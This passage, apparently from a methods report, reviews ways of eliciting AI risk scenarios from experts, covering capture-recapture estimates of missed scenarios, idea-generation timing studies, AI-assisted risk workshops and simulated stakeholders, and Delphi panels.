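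Capture-recapture puts a number on what is missing. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For scenarios, two teams work separately on the same product. Say one team lists 30 scenarios, the other lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of everything there was to find, then its 24 scenarios are 40% of the total, and the total is

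30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the teams listed 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different scenarios, so the estimated coverage is 70%, with 18 still missing.

The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently, that every scenario was equally easy to find, that the set of possible scenarios stayed the same between sessions, and that the analyst matched the lists correctly. A stricter matching rule that recognises only 8 shared scenarios raises the estimate from 60 to 90.

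The assumption that every scenario is equally easy to find is nearly always false. Suppose there are 20 obvious scenarios and 180 obscure ones. Each team lists 15 of the obvious ones. One team adds 15 obscure scenarios and the other adds 9, so their lists have 30 and 24 scenarios, as before. By chance, the teams should share about 11 of the obvious scenarios (15 × 15 / 20) and about one of the obscure ones (15 × 9 / 180), for a total of 12. The formula again gives an estimate of 60, although the true total is 200.

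Experts who think alike cause this error. They have read the same papers and worry about the same incidents, so their lists overlap heavily and the formula underestimates how many scenarios are left to find. Organisers can reduce the problem by making the teams as different as possible, for example by putting engineers in one and bereavement counsellors in the other. They should not assign the teams different topics, though, because that shrinks the overlap artificially and makes the estimate too high.

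With more than two lists, an analyst can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that relies on how many scenarios appear on just one list and how many on exactly two. The five experts who separately listed the risks of an AI companion came up with 35 different ones, 21 of them on just one list and 7 on exactly two. Chao's formula adds (4/5) × 21² / (2 × 7), or about 25 unlisted risks, for a total of roughly 60. Chao derived it as a lower bound. The two-team estimate of 18 missing scenarios is also best read as a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher if the teams had similar backgrounds.

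## Time limits

An organiser who suspects that a list is missing scenarios can run more workshops or longer ones. An extra hour with five experts takes five hours of expert time, so it is worthwhile only if they still have scenarios to add. Psychologists have measured how people produce ideas over time, but nearly always with tasks much shorter and simpler than a risk workshop.

### Ideas slow down and get slightly better

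In one of seven studies that Lucas and Nordgren (2015) report in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, 24 students spent ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. They averaged 21.8 ideas in that time and 15.0 more in a second ten minutes, about a third fewer. Outside raters found the second batch slightly more original, scoring it 1.88 against 1.76 on a three-point scale.

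People probably produce ideas more slowly over time because they start with what they already know. In the 60-second tasks in *To create or to recall?*, most early ideas were remembered, and newly invented ones became more common later. A remembered idea took 6.7 seconds on average, and a new one took 8.7. In a risk workshop, the remembered ideas would be the harms everyone has read about.

Later ideas tend to be more original, a pattern called the serial order effect. Creativity researchers often describe it as one of their most robust findings, but it is small. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *“Robust” but Tiny*, reanalysed 4,752 answers from 202 people who had two and a half minutes each to think of uses for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. Later answers were more creative as measured by human ratings, by how rarely other people gave the same answer, and by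 how far the answer's meaning was from the object's. But an answer's position explained at most 3.5% of the variation in creativity. In the human ratings, each step down the list added about 1.6% of the average score, and the gain levelled off towards the end. People who showed a strong effect with the paperclip were no more likely to show one with the rope, so an organiser can't identify "late bloomers" and give them extra time.

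Getting more ideas is a better reason to keep going than getting more original ones. Even if the ideas in the second ten minutes had been no more original than those in the first, the students would still have had 15 more to choose from. A risk list also needs more than originality, since a late idea may be unusual because it is far-fetched.

Barbot and colleagues describe research in which people wrote alone and then read their ideas to a group. The quality of the shared ideas peaked early and then declined, apparently because people opened with their best ideas to make a good impression. Cutting the reading round short could still lose important ideas in a risk workshop, because the ideas that make a good impression may not be the ones that matter most. Someone who knows of a skipped test may well leave it until last, so the organiser should collect the written sheets even if there is no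 time to read everything out.

### People stop too early

Before their second ten minutes, the Thanksgiving students predicted they would think of 9.8 more ideas. They produced about 50% more than that. Lucas and Nordgren found similar underestimates when people listed uses for a cardboard box, wrote advertising slogans and solved word puzzles. The error was much smaller for tasks that need little creativity, such as arithmetic.

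They also tested 45 performers from a sketch comedy festival, nearly all professionals or aspiring professionals, who wrote endings for a comic scene. The performers wrote 6.4 endings in the first four minutes, predicted they would write 5.3 in the next four, and wrote 6.1. They also underestimated their later output, but by less than the students did, and their output barely fell. This is the closest evidence on how experts behave, and it suggests people working in their own field may slow down less than students.

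When people can choose to stop, underestimating how many more ideas they could produce leads them to produce fewer. In another of the studies, people earned two cents for each way they could think of to increase donations to a cancer charity. After four minutes, they could pay a fee to continue or switch to an unpaid task. The share who switched was 30% when the fee was one cent and 62% when it was six cents. The people who switched earned 17 cents on average, while a comparison group that had to continue earned 30 cents. The harder people had found the first four minutes, the more likely they were to stop.

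People also wrongly expect their ideas to become less creative during a session. *The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020) reports eight studies of this belief. In the first, described in Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021), 165 people predicted how creative they would be in each minute of a five-minute task. They expected to get worse, but raters thought they got better. In a cartoon-caption contest for people who had trained at the Second City comedy school, entrants who believed that the best ideas come first submitted fewer captions, and judges rated fewer of theirs highly. Telling people about the illusion weakened it.

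A facilitator should set the length of the writing period in advance rather than ask whether everyone has finished. The Savannah River contractors' rule is to end the period once most people have stopped writing. This is more objective than asking, but someone who has stopped writing may be thinking about their next idea.

### Groups in a hurry

The persistence studies tested individuals, but a deadline can also change how people work together. Steven Karau and Janice Kelly reported in 1992 that groups under more time pressure spent less time on social talk, and that their performance rose and then fell as the pressure grew. Their explanation, the Attentional Focus Model, is that pressure makes a group concentrate on whatever seems most central to the task. A little pressure cuts out distractions, but a lot makes the group overlook things it needs. Karau and Kelly review research on the model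 in *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004).

The evidence for this rise and fall is mixed. Baumann (1998), in *Time Pressure, Performance, and Awareness of Group Members in Co-acting Groups*, points out that Karau and Kelly created pressure by shortening the time, which also makes a task harder. Baumann instead gave everyone the same time and varied the number of anagrams they had to solve. Performance again peaked at moderate pressure, even after adjusting for difficulty. But the participants sat together and worked separately, so the peak may come from how individuals react to pressure, not from teamwork. *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* tested three levels of pressure on a logic problem and found no such peak.

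Time pressure could do the most harm in a risk workshop by stopping people from sharing what only they know. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, asked groups of three to choose between two invented cholesterol drugs. Every member received the facts favouring the worse drug, but the facts favouring the better one were split among them, so a group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew. Groups chose the better drug more often when they had more time, and also when their information sheets marked which facts other members lacked.

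Other experiments with this kind of task have produced conflicting results on when time pressure hurts groups. Kelly and Karau found in 1999 that it hurt groups with a mild preference for the wrong drug and, if anything, helped groups with a strong preference for it. *Group interaction and group decision-making* reports harm only when the initial consensus was strong. Bowman criticises the 1999 experiment because even its high-pressure groups felt little pressure.

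A risk workshop has no single right answer, but its participants do know things the others don't, as the neurologist and the engineer did in the epilepsy story. A hurried group would probably focus on filling the board with notes and skip the conversation that connects these facts. Bowman's marked sheets suggest an easy precaution, which is to have each participant say at the start what they know that the others probably don't.

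Kelly and the psychologist Joseph McGrath proposed that groups keep working at the pace set by their first deadline, an idea known as social entrainment. If they are right, a rushed warm-up could make the whole session hasty. *Task context changes* reports that teams were less creative after an unexpected change in the time available or the workload. A facilitator who is running late should therefore drop a whole stage rather than shorten each one.

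### Breaks and short rounds

Individuals often do better on a creative task after a break from it. Breslin, a management researcher, notes that the effect is less clear for groups that spend the break together. A break in a workshop may therefore do little more than let people rest.

Alternating solo and group rounds is better supported. In two brainstorming studies in her dissertation, Korde found that people who alternated produced more ideas than groups that worked together throughout, but not significantly more than people who worked alone throughout. Ahn and Park (2026) reviewed the small literature on which should come first. They suggest that either order may increase the number of ideas, and that starting with solo work may help with choosing among them.

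A facilitator can also split the topic into parts and time each one. If each new question restarts people at the Thanksgiving students' opening rate, a 40-minute session would yield about 87 ideas from four ten-minute questions (4 × 21.8), or about 74 from two twenty-minute questions (2 × 36.8). But the shorter rounds collect only the ideas that come first, and the four lists may repeat one another. For a risk list, two longer rounds seem better, because the obvious risks will come up anyway.

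### Dividing up 105 minutes

The following plan, for five people in a session as long as the Salieri workshops, is invented.

| Stage | Minutes | What is lost by cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the product and what counts as a risk | 15 | Precision: people write "mental health" |
| Write alone | 20 | The less obvious risks |
| Read out in turn | 20 | The chance to build on other people's risks |
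| Break | 5 | Rest |
| Write alone again | 10 | Risks prompted by what others read out |
| Build full scenarios in two subgroups | 25 | Preconditions and failed safeguards |
| Suggest mitigations | 10 | Remedies |

Five experts might list 35 different risks. Reading them out at half a minute each takes about 18 minutes, which just fits, but there isn't time to build them all into scenarios. If a subgroup needs five minutes to turn one note into a full chain of events, the two subgroups complete ten chains in 25 minutes. All 35 would take them nearly an hour and a half, and the session would last about two hours and three-quarters.

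Ten more minutes of writing would therefore reduce the number of full scenarios from ten to six. That may be worthwhile if the organiser can reach the participants afterwards, because they can fill in the missing steps by email. If not, the time for full scenarios should not be cut, since an analyst would have to guess at the preconditions. Mitigations are the easiest stage to drop, because other people can suggest them later from a well-written scenario.

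Connie Gersick (1989), in *Marking Time*, found that groups tend to change their approach about halfway through their allotted time. The break is therefore placed near the middle, a natural moment to move from listing risks to developing them. A late start is most likely to cut into the last stage. In the workshops where teams had an AI assistant, they turned to it as time ran out.

### Six hours and two days

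*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes five six-hour workshops with 43 trust and safety specialists, who deal with abuse on online platforms. They specialized in child safety, election integrity, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Breaks took 70 minutes and a lesson on generative AI took 45. Participants spent about 35 minutes writing alone, in three short sessions, each followed by a group discussion.

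In the last short writing exercise, participants had about 15 minutes to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduces harm in their field. They then spent about 45 minutes reading the stories aloud and discussing them, or around five minutes for each of the eight to ten people in a room. The workshops show that busy specialists can write and share a short story in about an hour, but a risk scenario may need more than 15 minutes of writing because, unlike a hopeful story, it has to explain how each safeguard failed. Participants discussed attackers in a separate half-hour session with no writing.

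Longer formats use far more of people's time for each thing they produce.

| Format | Hours of participants' time | Written output |
|---|---|---|
| Three Salieri teams of about five, 105 minutes each | 26 | 80 risks, 29 benefits, 54 mitigations |
| Trust and safety workshops, 43 people for six hours | 258 | 224 cards, 28 stories |
| Threatcasting, 47 people for two seven-hour days | 658 | Up to 15 detailed stories per round |

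The Salieri teams spent about 20 minutes of participants' time on each risk, even if all their time is counted towards the risks and none towards the benefits and mitigations they also produced. A threatcasting story takes about 44 hours of participants' time if the group completes one round. The story is much more detailed than a sticky note, but 44 hours would also be enough for five more short workshops with new people. These totals can't show which is the better use of time, because the groups had different people, topics and aims. Nordgren suggests in Kellogg Insight that everyone work alone for another hour and the group meet again the following week, which would allow time for second thoughts without a two-day workshop.

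### An experiment on session length

No study appears to have varied the length of sessions in which experts generate AI risks. In ordinary creative tasks, researchers have shown that people produce ideas more slowly as time passes, that later ideas are slightly more original, and that people underestimate what they would produce with extra time. Lucas and Nordgren used idea-generation tasks that lasted only 4 to 20 minutes, and they call for research on longer ones. Applying these results to a 105-minute workshop assumes that the pattern continues for an hour or more, that tiredness doesn't reverse it, and that it holds for thinking up chains of events as well as for listing uses of a paperclip.

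A direct test would randomly assign groups of five experts to 15, 30 or 60 minutes of idea generation on the same product, with the same prompt. The groups would have to know their limit beforehand, because people who expect an hour pace themselves differently from people who expect 15 minutes. Software would record when each note appeared. People who didn't know which group wrote which notes would then merge duplicates under a fixed rule and rate the risks for plausibility, severity and novelty. They would also count how many notes contained a full chain.

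The main comparison should be between the list from one 60-minute group and the pooled lists from two 30-minute groups and from four 15-minute groups, so that the experts' total time is constant. If the pooled lists contain more good risks, organisers should recruit more people and keep sessions short. The analysis should also count each group's 15-minute introduction. This makes the shortest sessions less efficient, because four of them take 120 minutes in total, compared with 75 for the single long one.

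Such a study would need about 390 experts to compare three lengths. Detecting a large difference between two lengths (0.8 of a standard deviation) takes about 26 groups per length, or 78 groups of five people in total. A smaller study could test only the silent writing stage, with 78 experts working alone. It would show when people run out of risks to write down, but not how long they need to talk.

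## Shared boards, starting lists and AI assistants

An organiser who can't get more experts or more time can still change the group's tools, which might be anything from printed cards to a language model that suggests risks. A good tool could bring up harms nobody in the room would have thought of, but it could also pull everyone towards the same few ideas.

### Cards and shared boards

Judgment Call is a card game in which players imagine the reviews that users might leave for a product and discuss the reasons behind them. A team working on the griefbot might write a one-star review that reads, "It told my son his grandad would have wanted him to leave school." The review gives the team a user and a harm, so they only have to work out how the harm happened. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe another pack, Value Cards, in *AI LEGO*. It combines cards about affected people, cards about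 the model and a checklist. They say it helps people discuss a model's social effects, but a better discussion may not produce a longer list of risks.

A shared digital board could do more to lengthen the list, because everyone can write at once. The Salieri sessions lost most of this advantage because one coordinator took notes for the whole team. Some participants wanted software to turn speech into notes, which would save the coordinator's typing, but people would still have to take turns talking.

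### AI LEGO

Wu and colleagues first interviewed eight people who build AI products. Several said that developers' early plans were too technical or too scattered for other colleagues to see where harm might arise. The researchers then built AI LEGO, a web tool that turns the plan into a chain of blocks, one for each stage of development, such as choosing the training data. Developers fill in each block by following a prompt. Product managers and designers then open the blocks and answer questions about them, such as whether the measures of success are good enough. In the full version, they can also invent people affected by the product and have GPT-4 write how each might react to the plan.

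To test it, the researchers put 18 practitioners into six teams of strangers, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote plans for three products based on real incidents, and the other two reviewed the plans separately, each using a different tool for each product. The plain alternative was a Google document with a table from Microsoft's Harm Modeling framework.

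| Tool | Average problems found per reviewer | Median likelihood (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google document with a harm table | 1.9 | 2 |
| Blocks and questions | 3.7 | 3 |
| Blocks, questions and simulated people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Severity didn't differ significantly between the tools. Two of the researchers scored the harms without knowing which tool had produced them, and their agreement before discussion was only moderate.

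The increase from 1.9 to 3.7 could have two causes. Reviewers in the plain condition had no questions for each stage, and they read plans that developers had written without prompts, which several found full of jargon. The increase from 3.7 to 5.6 is easier to interpret because only the simulated people were new, but part of it may come from reviewers working longer. A task ended when the reviewer reported running out of ideas, after about 15 minutes, and people tend to stop too early. A tool that keeps offering another point of view keeps them working, though a facilitator who sets a fixed writing period might get some of the same benefit without software.

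The study also measured reviewers working alone. The product manager and the designer never discussed a plan, so the results don't show whether the blocks help a group discussing one.

### Structured methods against a blank page

Govers and colleagues did test groups. After five workshops with 28 people to design an AI tool, they ran ten more with 54 people to evaluate it. Six teams worked on the Salieri companion, one for each combination of method (Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping or a blank page) and condition (with or without the tool). Four teams worked on ArcLight, the kidney system, using only the two structured methods. An appendix caption gives the number of ArcLight workshops as three, but the participant table lists four, and the total of 54 people includes all four.

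Five raters, whom Govers and colleagues call experts, scored every item. They came from a pool of 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. To qualify, they had to use AI at least three times a week and work in law or AI engineering, but they did not need any knowledge of loneliness or kidneys.

The raters gave the companion's risks these average scores:

| Method | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
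|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Empathy Mapping | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |

Govers and colleagues saw a clear advantage for structured methods and dropped the blank page from the kidney workshops. The scores support this view for Empathy Mapping, although the blank page scored higher on the novelty of the benefits people listed (2.12 against 1.90). The Futures Wheel's first ring did about as well as the blank page, and its outer rings were less plausible, as one would expect when each ring adds another step to the chain of consequences.

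For the kidney system, the two structured methods ranked in the opposite order. First-ring risks from the Futures Wheel averaged 3.95 for severity and 1.93 for novelty, against 3.30 and 1.66 for Empathy Mapping. Perhaps a map of one person's thoughts and feelings suits a companion better than a system whose harms reach patients through hospital rules. But one team may simply have been better than another. Each combination had only one team, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the team.

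Many of the differences are statistically significant, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. The statistical model accounts for the method and the AI tool but apparently not for the team, so hundreds of scores for a few teams' notes can make a small difference look certain. The companion scores also seem to include risks from the design workshops, since they cover 256 risks and the six test teams produced only 176. These sessions are therefore weak evidence that some structured methods work better than starting from a blank page for some products, and they give little reason to expect a Futures Wheel to raise the average quality of a list.

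### What the AI tool added

The first version of the tool posted a new idea on the board every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version, which ran on GPT-4.1, responded only when asked. It could give a hint of a few words about a neglected area, write or refine a risk, benefit or mitigation, group the notes, and look up related real incidents.

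| Teams | Benefits | Risks | Mitigations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion, no AI (3 teams) | 29 | 80 | 54 | 163 |
| Companion, with AI (3 teams) | 68 | 96 | 78 | 242 |
| Kidney system, no AI (2 teams) | 27 | 42 | 29 | 98 |
| Kidney system, with AI (2 teams) | 33 | 46 | 59 | 138 |

Teams with the tool produced 48% more items for the companion, as Govers and colleagues report. Govers and colleagues also report 22% more for the kidney system, but the totals give 41%. The 22% figure matches only the benefits, of which there were 33 with the tool and 27 without it.

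Teams with the tool listed only 20% more risks for the companion and 10% more for the kidney system, much smaller gains than in total items. About half of the companion teams' extra items were benefits, and 30 of the kidney teams' 40 extra items were mitigations. The kidney teams' four extra risks are hardly a gain, because the teams with the tool had 14 members between them, compared with 11 in the teams without it.

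Raters scored the companion risks higher when teams had the tool, at 3.86 against 3.56 for plausibility and 3.56 against 3.30 for severity. Novelty scores were nearly the same (1.83 against 1.80). Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that held for the companion teams, people wrote at least 181 of the 242 items, more than the 163 from teams without the tool. The AI's suggestions may have prompted people to think of more ideas, or these teams may have had more to say anyway.

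Some of the rise in scores may come from how the notes were worded. The tool prompted GPT-4.1 to use a verb, an object and concrete detail in under ten words, and a note in that form is easier to judge plausible than a hurried note about the same risk. Govers and colleagues also noticed that people's risks were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do, so average scores can rise even as the list gets narrower.

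For the kidney system, the tool made only a few differences. Risks were more specific to the product (1.96 against 1.75 out of 3) and mitigations seemed more effective (3.85 against 3.68 out of 5), but benefits were less specific. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. This is plausible, because a team has to recognise a good suggestion before it can build on it. But the tool may also have made little difference because GPT-4.1 knew too little about transplants, or because raters without medical training missed improvements that a surgeon would see. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so newer ones may know more about transplants.

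The tool also made the companion teams feel more in control (2.89 against 2.04 without it, on five-point scales), less anxious (1.77 against 2.47) and more willing to use the product or recommend it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is an odd result for a risk assessment. A pre-mortem has the opposite effect, lowering confidence in a plan. The teams with the tool may have felt better because they listed more than twice as many benefits. An organiser who wants a critical session could use a version that suggests only risks.

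### Letting simulated stakeholders go first

In Zhou and colleagues' three-step system, language models hold their own session before any people meet, and people then receive the resulting list.

It begins with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. The language model takes each role in turn and names other kinds of people who affect the product or are affected by it. The model then repeats this with each newly named role, a process called snowballing.

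The system can then link two roles if one named the other, and it removes any loops so that information flows one way. Each simulated person reads the risks written by the roles that feed into it, then writes its own. The researchers compared a hierarchy, a random network and a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters joined by a few long links.

Finally, the system ranks the risks by the position of the roles that raised them. Degree centrality counts a role's links. Betweenness centrality counts how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose that a developer, a designer and a product manager are all linked to one another, and so are a therapist, a pharmacist and a regulator. A parent is linked only to the designer and the therapist, and nothing else joins the two groups. Ignoring the direction of the links, the centralities are:

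| Role | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2 | 9 |
| Designer | 3 | 8 |
| Therapist | 3 | 8 |
| Each of the others | 2 | 0 |

The parent has only two links but lies between all nine pairs of roles that cross from one group to the other. Ranking by betweenness therefore favours risks the parent raises, on the theory that someone who deals with both groups sees harms that neither group would. But a risk's score is the sum of the betweenness of every role that raised it, so the ranking also favours risks that several roles raise. A risk raised by both the designer and the therapist would score 16, against 9 for one that only the parent raised.

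Zhou and colleagues scored versions of this system using the 108 practitioner risks that matched something a model had produced. Some of the results, on a scale stretched to five points, were:

| Version | Novelty | Average of the other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering as an expert | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Several simulated people, no designed network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 | 3.19 |
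| Random network, snowballed roles | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small-world network, snowballed roles | 3.48 | 3.99 |

The three network versions here all rank risks by betweenness.

Snowballing made a far bigger difference than the network, which the paper emphasises. Adding roles by snowballing raised the small-world network's novelty score from 2.36 to 3.48, while replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it from 3.22 to 3.48. With only the five starting roles, the network did hardly better than a single model. On the raters' own three-point scale, both gains are half as large. The paper gives no margins of error, and the top score among 28 network versions will usually be a little too high.

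An organiser can use the main finding without building a network by repeatedly asking a model, or a few colleagues, who else the product affects. The answers can serve as prompts or, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, as a list of people to invite. If a simulated mental health advocate raises serious risks, for example, the organiser has a reason to invite a real one.

### A starting list or a blank page

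To test whether the simulated list helps people, Zhou and colleagues had six teams of young chatbot users read a report listing risks from the network. Five other teams read a report listing the same number of risks from AI practitioners. All eleven teams then made a Futures Wheel.

| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
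| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the network's list found more socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5 against 0). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network's list helps people think further ahead. But they don't report a statistical test, and one or two talkative teams out of eleven could account for much of the gap. They also counted and classified the teams' risks without rating them, and all the extra risks came from the outer rings, where Govers's raters found Futures Wheel risks least plausible.

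The lists differ in wording as well as source. The practitioners' list includes entries such as "Difficulties in legislating effectively", which are hard to develop further. The network's list has plainer sentences with a cause and an effect, such as "Staff may fear losing jobs if emotional support becomes automated", so it is easier to answer "what happens next?" about them. Rewriting the practitioners' risks in the same style might have closed some of the gap.

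The practitioners' list may also have been made partly with AI. Zhou and colleagues say the list came from blank-slate workshops in which 45 practitioners generated 244 risks. Nine of Govers's companion workshops had the same number of participants in total and the same split between men and women, and six of those nine had an AI tool on the board. If these were the same people, the comparison is partly between two AI-assisted lists.

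The experiment had no teams that started without a list, so it can't show whether either list is better than a blank page. The argument for a list is that people who start with nothing spend their energy on the obvious risks, while a team that already has those written down may think of a broader range. A list also keeps people from forgetting well-known harms, which matters to a company that has to show a regulator it considered them.

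The argument against giving teams a list is that it may anchor them, so that they stay close to whatever they see first. Some of the results fit this. The practitioners' list mentions hacking and privacy, and the teams that read it found more risks of that kind (1.5 against 1.0 per team). The network's list, as printed, has no entry on either, although a companion that hears people's secrets is an obvious target. But the teams weren't only copying, since those that read the practitioners' list found fewer socioeconomic risks even though it has more entries under "systemic impact".

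Anchoring seems the more serious of the two worries for a workshop of specialists, because an organiser can add well-known risks to a list afterwards but can't easily recover what a nurse would have written without seeing one. As with a model's list in a pre-mortem, it is safer to hand out the list after people have written down their own ideas. A good test would compare teams that got a list at the start, after twenty minutes, or never, and would count only risks that weren't on the list.

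### How far to trust the two studies

Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs is an author of both Govers's study and Zhou's. His colleagues there worked on both studies and on *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system that uses a language model to list the uses of an AI technology and classify how risky each one is. In nine studies with 25 practitioners, people rated its uses of facial recognition as realistic. The overlap in researchers doesn't make the findings wrong, and the laboratory has published enough detail for readers to check the numbers. But Govers's and Zhou's studies, which tested 21 teams between them, share a product, a similar set of ratings, a recruitment site for raters and some of the same workshops, so they don't count as two separate confirmations that AI helps.

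The independent studies looked at other tasks. *AI LEGO* is the closest in subject, but its reviewers worked alone. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) studied 24 people brainstorming online in groups of three, with and without generative AI. The groups with AI came up with significantly fewer ideas of their own, and the quality of ideas didn't change significantly.

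### When an assistant should step in

Govers and colleagues recommend "less AI early, more AI later". Early in a session, the assistant should offer hints rather than finished ideas, and only when people are stuck. Later, it can group notes, find duplicates and suggest mitigations. This advice matches how their participants used the tool and what they said they liked. Most teams used it when ideas ran out or time ran short, and one participant said nobody in the group wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas.

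However, late use had a drawback. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". No team in the study was assigned to use the tool early or late, so the advice is based on preferences and observation.

*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did control the timing and found the opposite. In it, 148 teams of three Chinese students designed products in 40 minutes, with 15 minutes to think of ideas, 15 to choose and develop them, and 10 for a final check. Some teams could use a language model only in the first stage, some only in the second, some throughout and some not at all. Four industry professionals scored the proposals on a seven-point scale without knowing which teams had used the model. Teams with early access averaged 4.88, those with late access 4.52 and those with no access 4.39. Late access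 was not significantly better than no access, and access throughout was no better than early access alone.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to whether the AI's suggestions arrive before or after a team compares its options. Early teams had about 20 ideas to choose from, compared with about four for teams without AI, and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Late teams got their suggestions after they had chosen. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, and sometimes pasted in text that their teammates had never seen in the chat. This fits the participant's remark about being less critical, since a suggestion that arrives near the deadline gets little scrutiny.

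But early access also reduced the number of ideas that teams wrote down themselves, from 3.9 to 1.3. This matters more in a risk workshop than in product design. A design team can accept the drop if its final product is better, but a risk team mostly wants knowledge that its members have and the model lacks. A risk team also keeps the whole list, so someone can check late suggestions after the session.

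Research on individuals suggests the same. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health. Those who had to think of at least three ideas before using GPT-4 ended up with more ideas, and ideas less like the model's, than those who had it from the start. They also spent about 24% longer on the task, which may explain some of the extra ideas but probably not the difference in similarity.

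Separate workshops that rely on the same model can also produce similar ideas. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment on creative tasks, in which raters had found ChatGPT users' ideas more creative. In the most extreme case, designing a toy, only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, while all of the human ideas were.

This would also distort any estimate of how much a list has missed. In the earlier example, two teams listed 30 and 24 scenarios with 12 in common, which gave an estimated total of 60. If an assistant had led both teams to the same six scenarios, replacing six on each list that the other team had not found, the lists would have had 18 in common. The estimate would have dropped to 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, although the product would be just as dangerous. If an analyst plans to compare teams' lists, the teams should work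 without an assistant, or at least mark which notes came from one. Govers and colleagues marked AI-generated notes on the board with special symbols.

In the 105-minute plan, an AI assistant probably fits best in the second round of solo writing, which starts after an hour. By then, everyone has written down their own risks and the group has heard them, so the assistant can't displace them. It can still suggest people or situations that nobody has mentioned, and 35 minutes remain for the group to question what it adds. A hint of a few words seems safer than a finished risk, because the hint leaves the expert to work out the chain of events. Grouping notes can wait until after the session, when an analyst has time to check the result.

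## Workshops compared with surveys, Delphi panels and simulated experts

Instead of holding a workshop, an organiser can send out a questionnaire, which reaches experts who would not give up an afternoon, or have a language model simulate six participants in a few minutes. These methods produce different kinds of results, so whether either can replace a workshop depends on what the organiser needs.

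### New scenarios and scores for old ones

Workshops generate new scenarios, while surveys usually collect ratings of items that somebody has already listed. For example, a workshop might come up with a scenario nobody has listed, in which a widow loses her savings by following the advice of a chatbot that imitates her late husband. This is especially likely if one participant has worked with bereaved people. A survey that lists "fraud and scams" can produce only a number, such as an average severity of 3.8 out of 5. A respondent may have had the widow's situation in mind, but the average wouldn't show it.

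Survey scores are still useful because they can help a company choose which three risks to work on first, which a workshop's list doesn't do. When a few hundred people score the same items on one scale, the organiser can also compare lawyers with engineers, or this year with last year.

The kind of result a method gives depends on whether participants could change the list, not on the method's name. Participants can add items in a survey that has an empty text box, and they score items in a workshop that ends with a vote.

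### How a Delphi panel works

A Delphi panel answers the same survey several times. The experts answer separately and give their reasons. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again and may revise their answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application in 1963.

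Suppose five experts rate the harm from over-reliance on a chatbot companion at 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5. The expert who answered 5 explains that she treats epilepsy and that some of her patients ask a chatbot before they ask her. In the second round, two of the others raise their ratings, giving 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The panel has used knowledge that only one member had, without meeting. If she had instead moved down to 3 because no one else shared her view, the ratings would be 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The experts would agree more closely on a worse answer, so agreement alone doesn't show that a panel has improved.

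The Delphi procedure removes two of the main problems of group discussions, because experts don't have to wait for a turn to speak and junior experts can't tell which comments came from a famous professor. But it is a poor way to build a chain of events. Each expert would have to guess which facts in a list of anonymous comments mattered, then wait weeks for a reply.

In the first round of a classic Delphi study, experts propose items and the coordinator merges them. Scoring starts in the second round. The first round is like a nominal group conducted by post, and experts can use it to identify new risks. Many researchers now skip this open round and start with a ready-made list.

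### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi panel of this second kind, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

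The first round ran in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. They did this again in November. The software filled in each person's earlier answers. This saved time, but an expert who changed nothing confirmed the old answer by default. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

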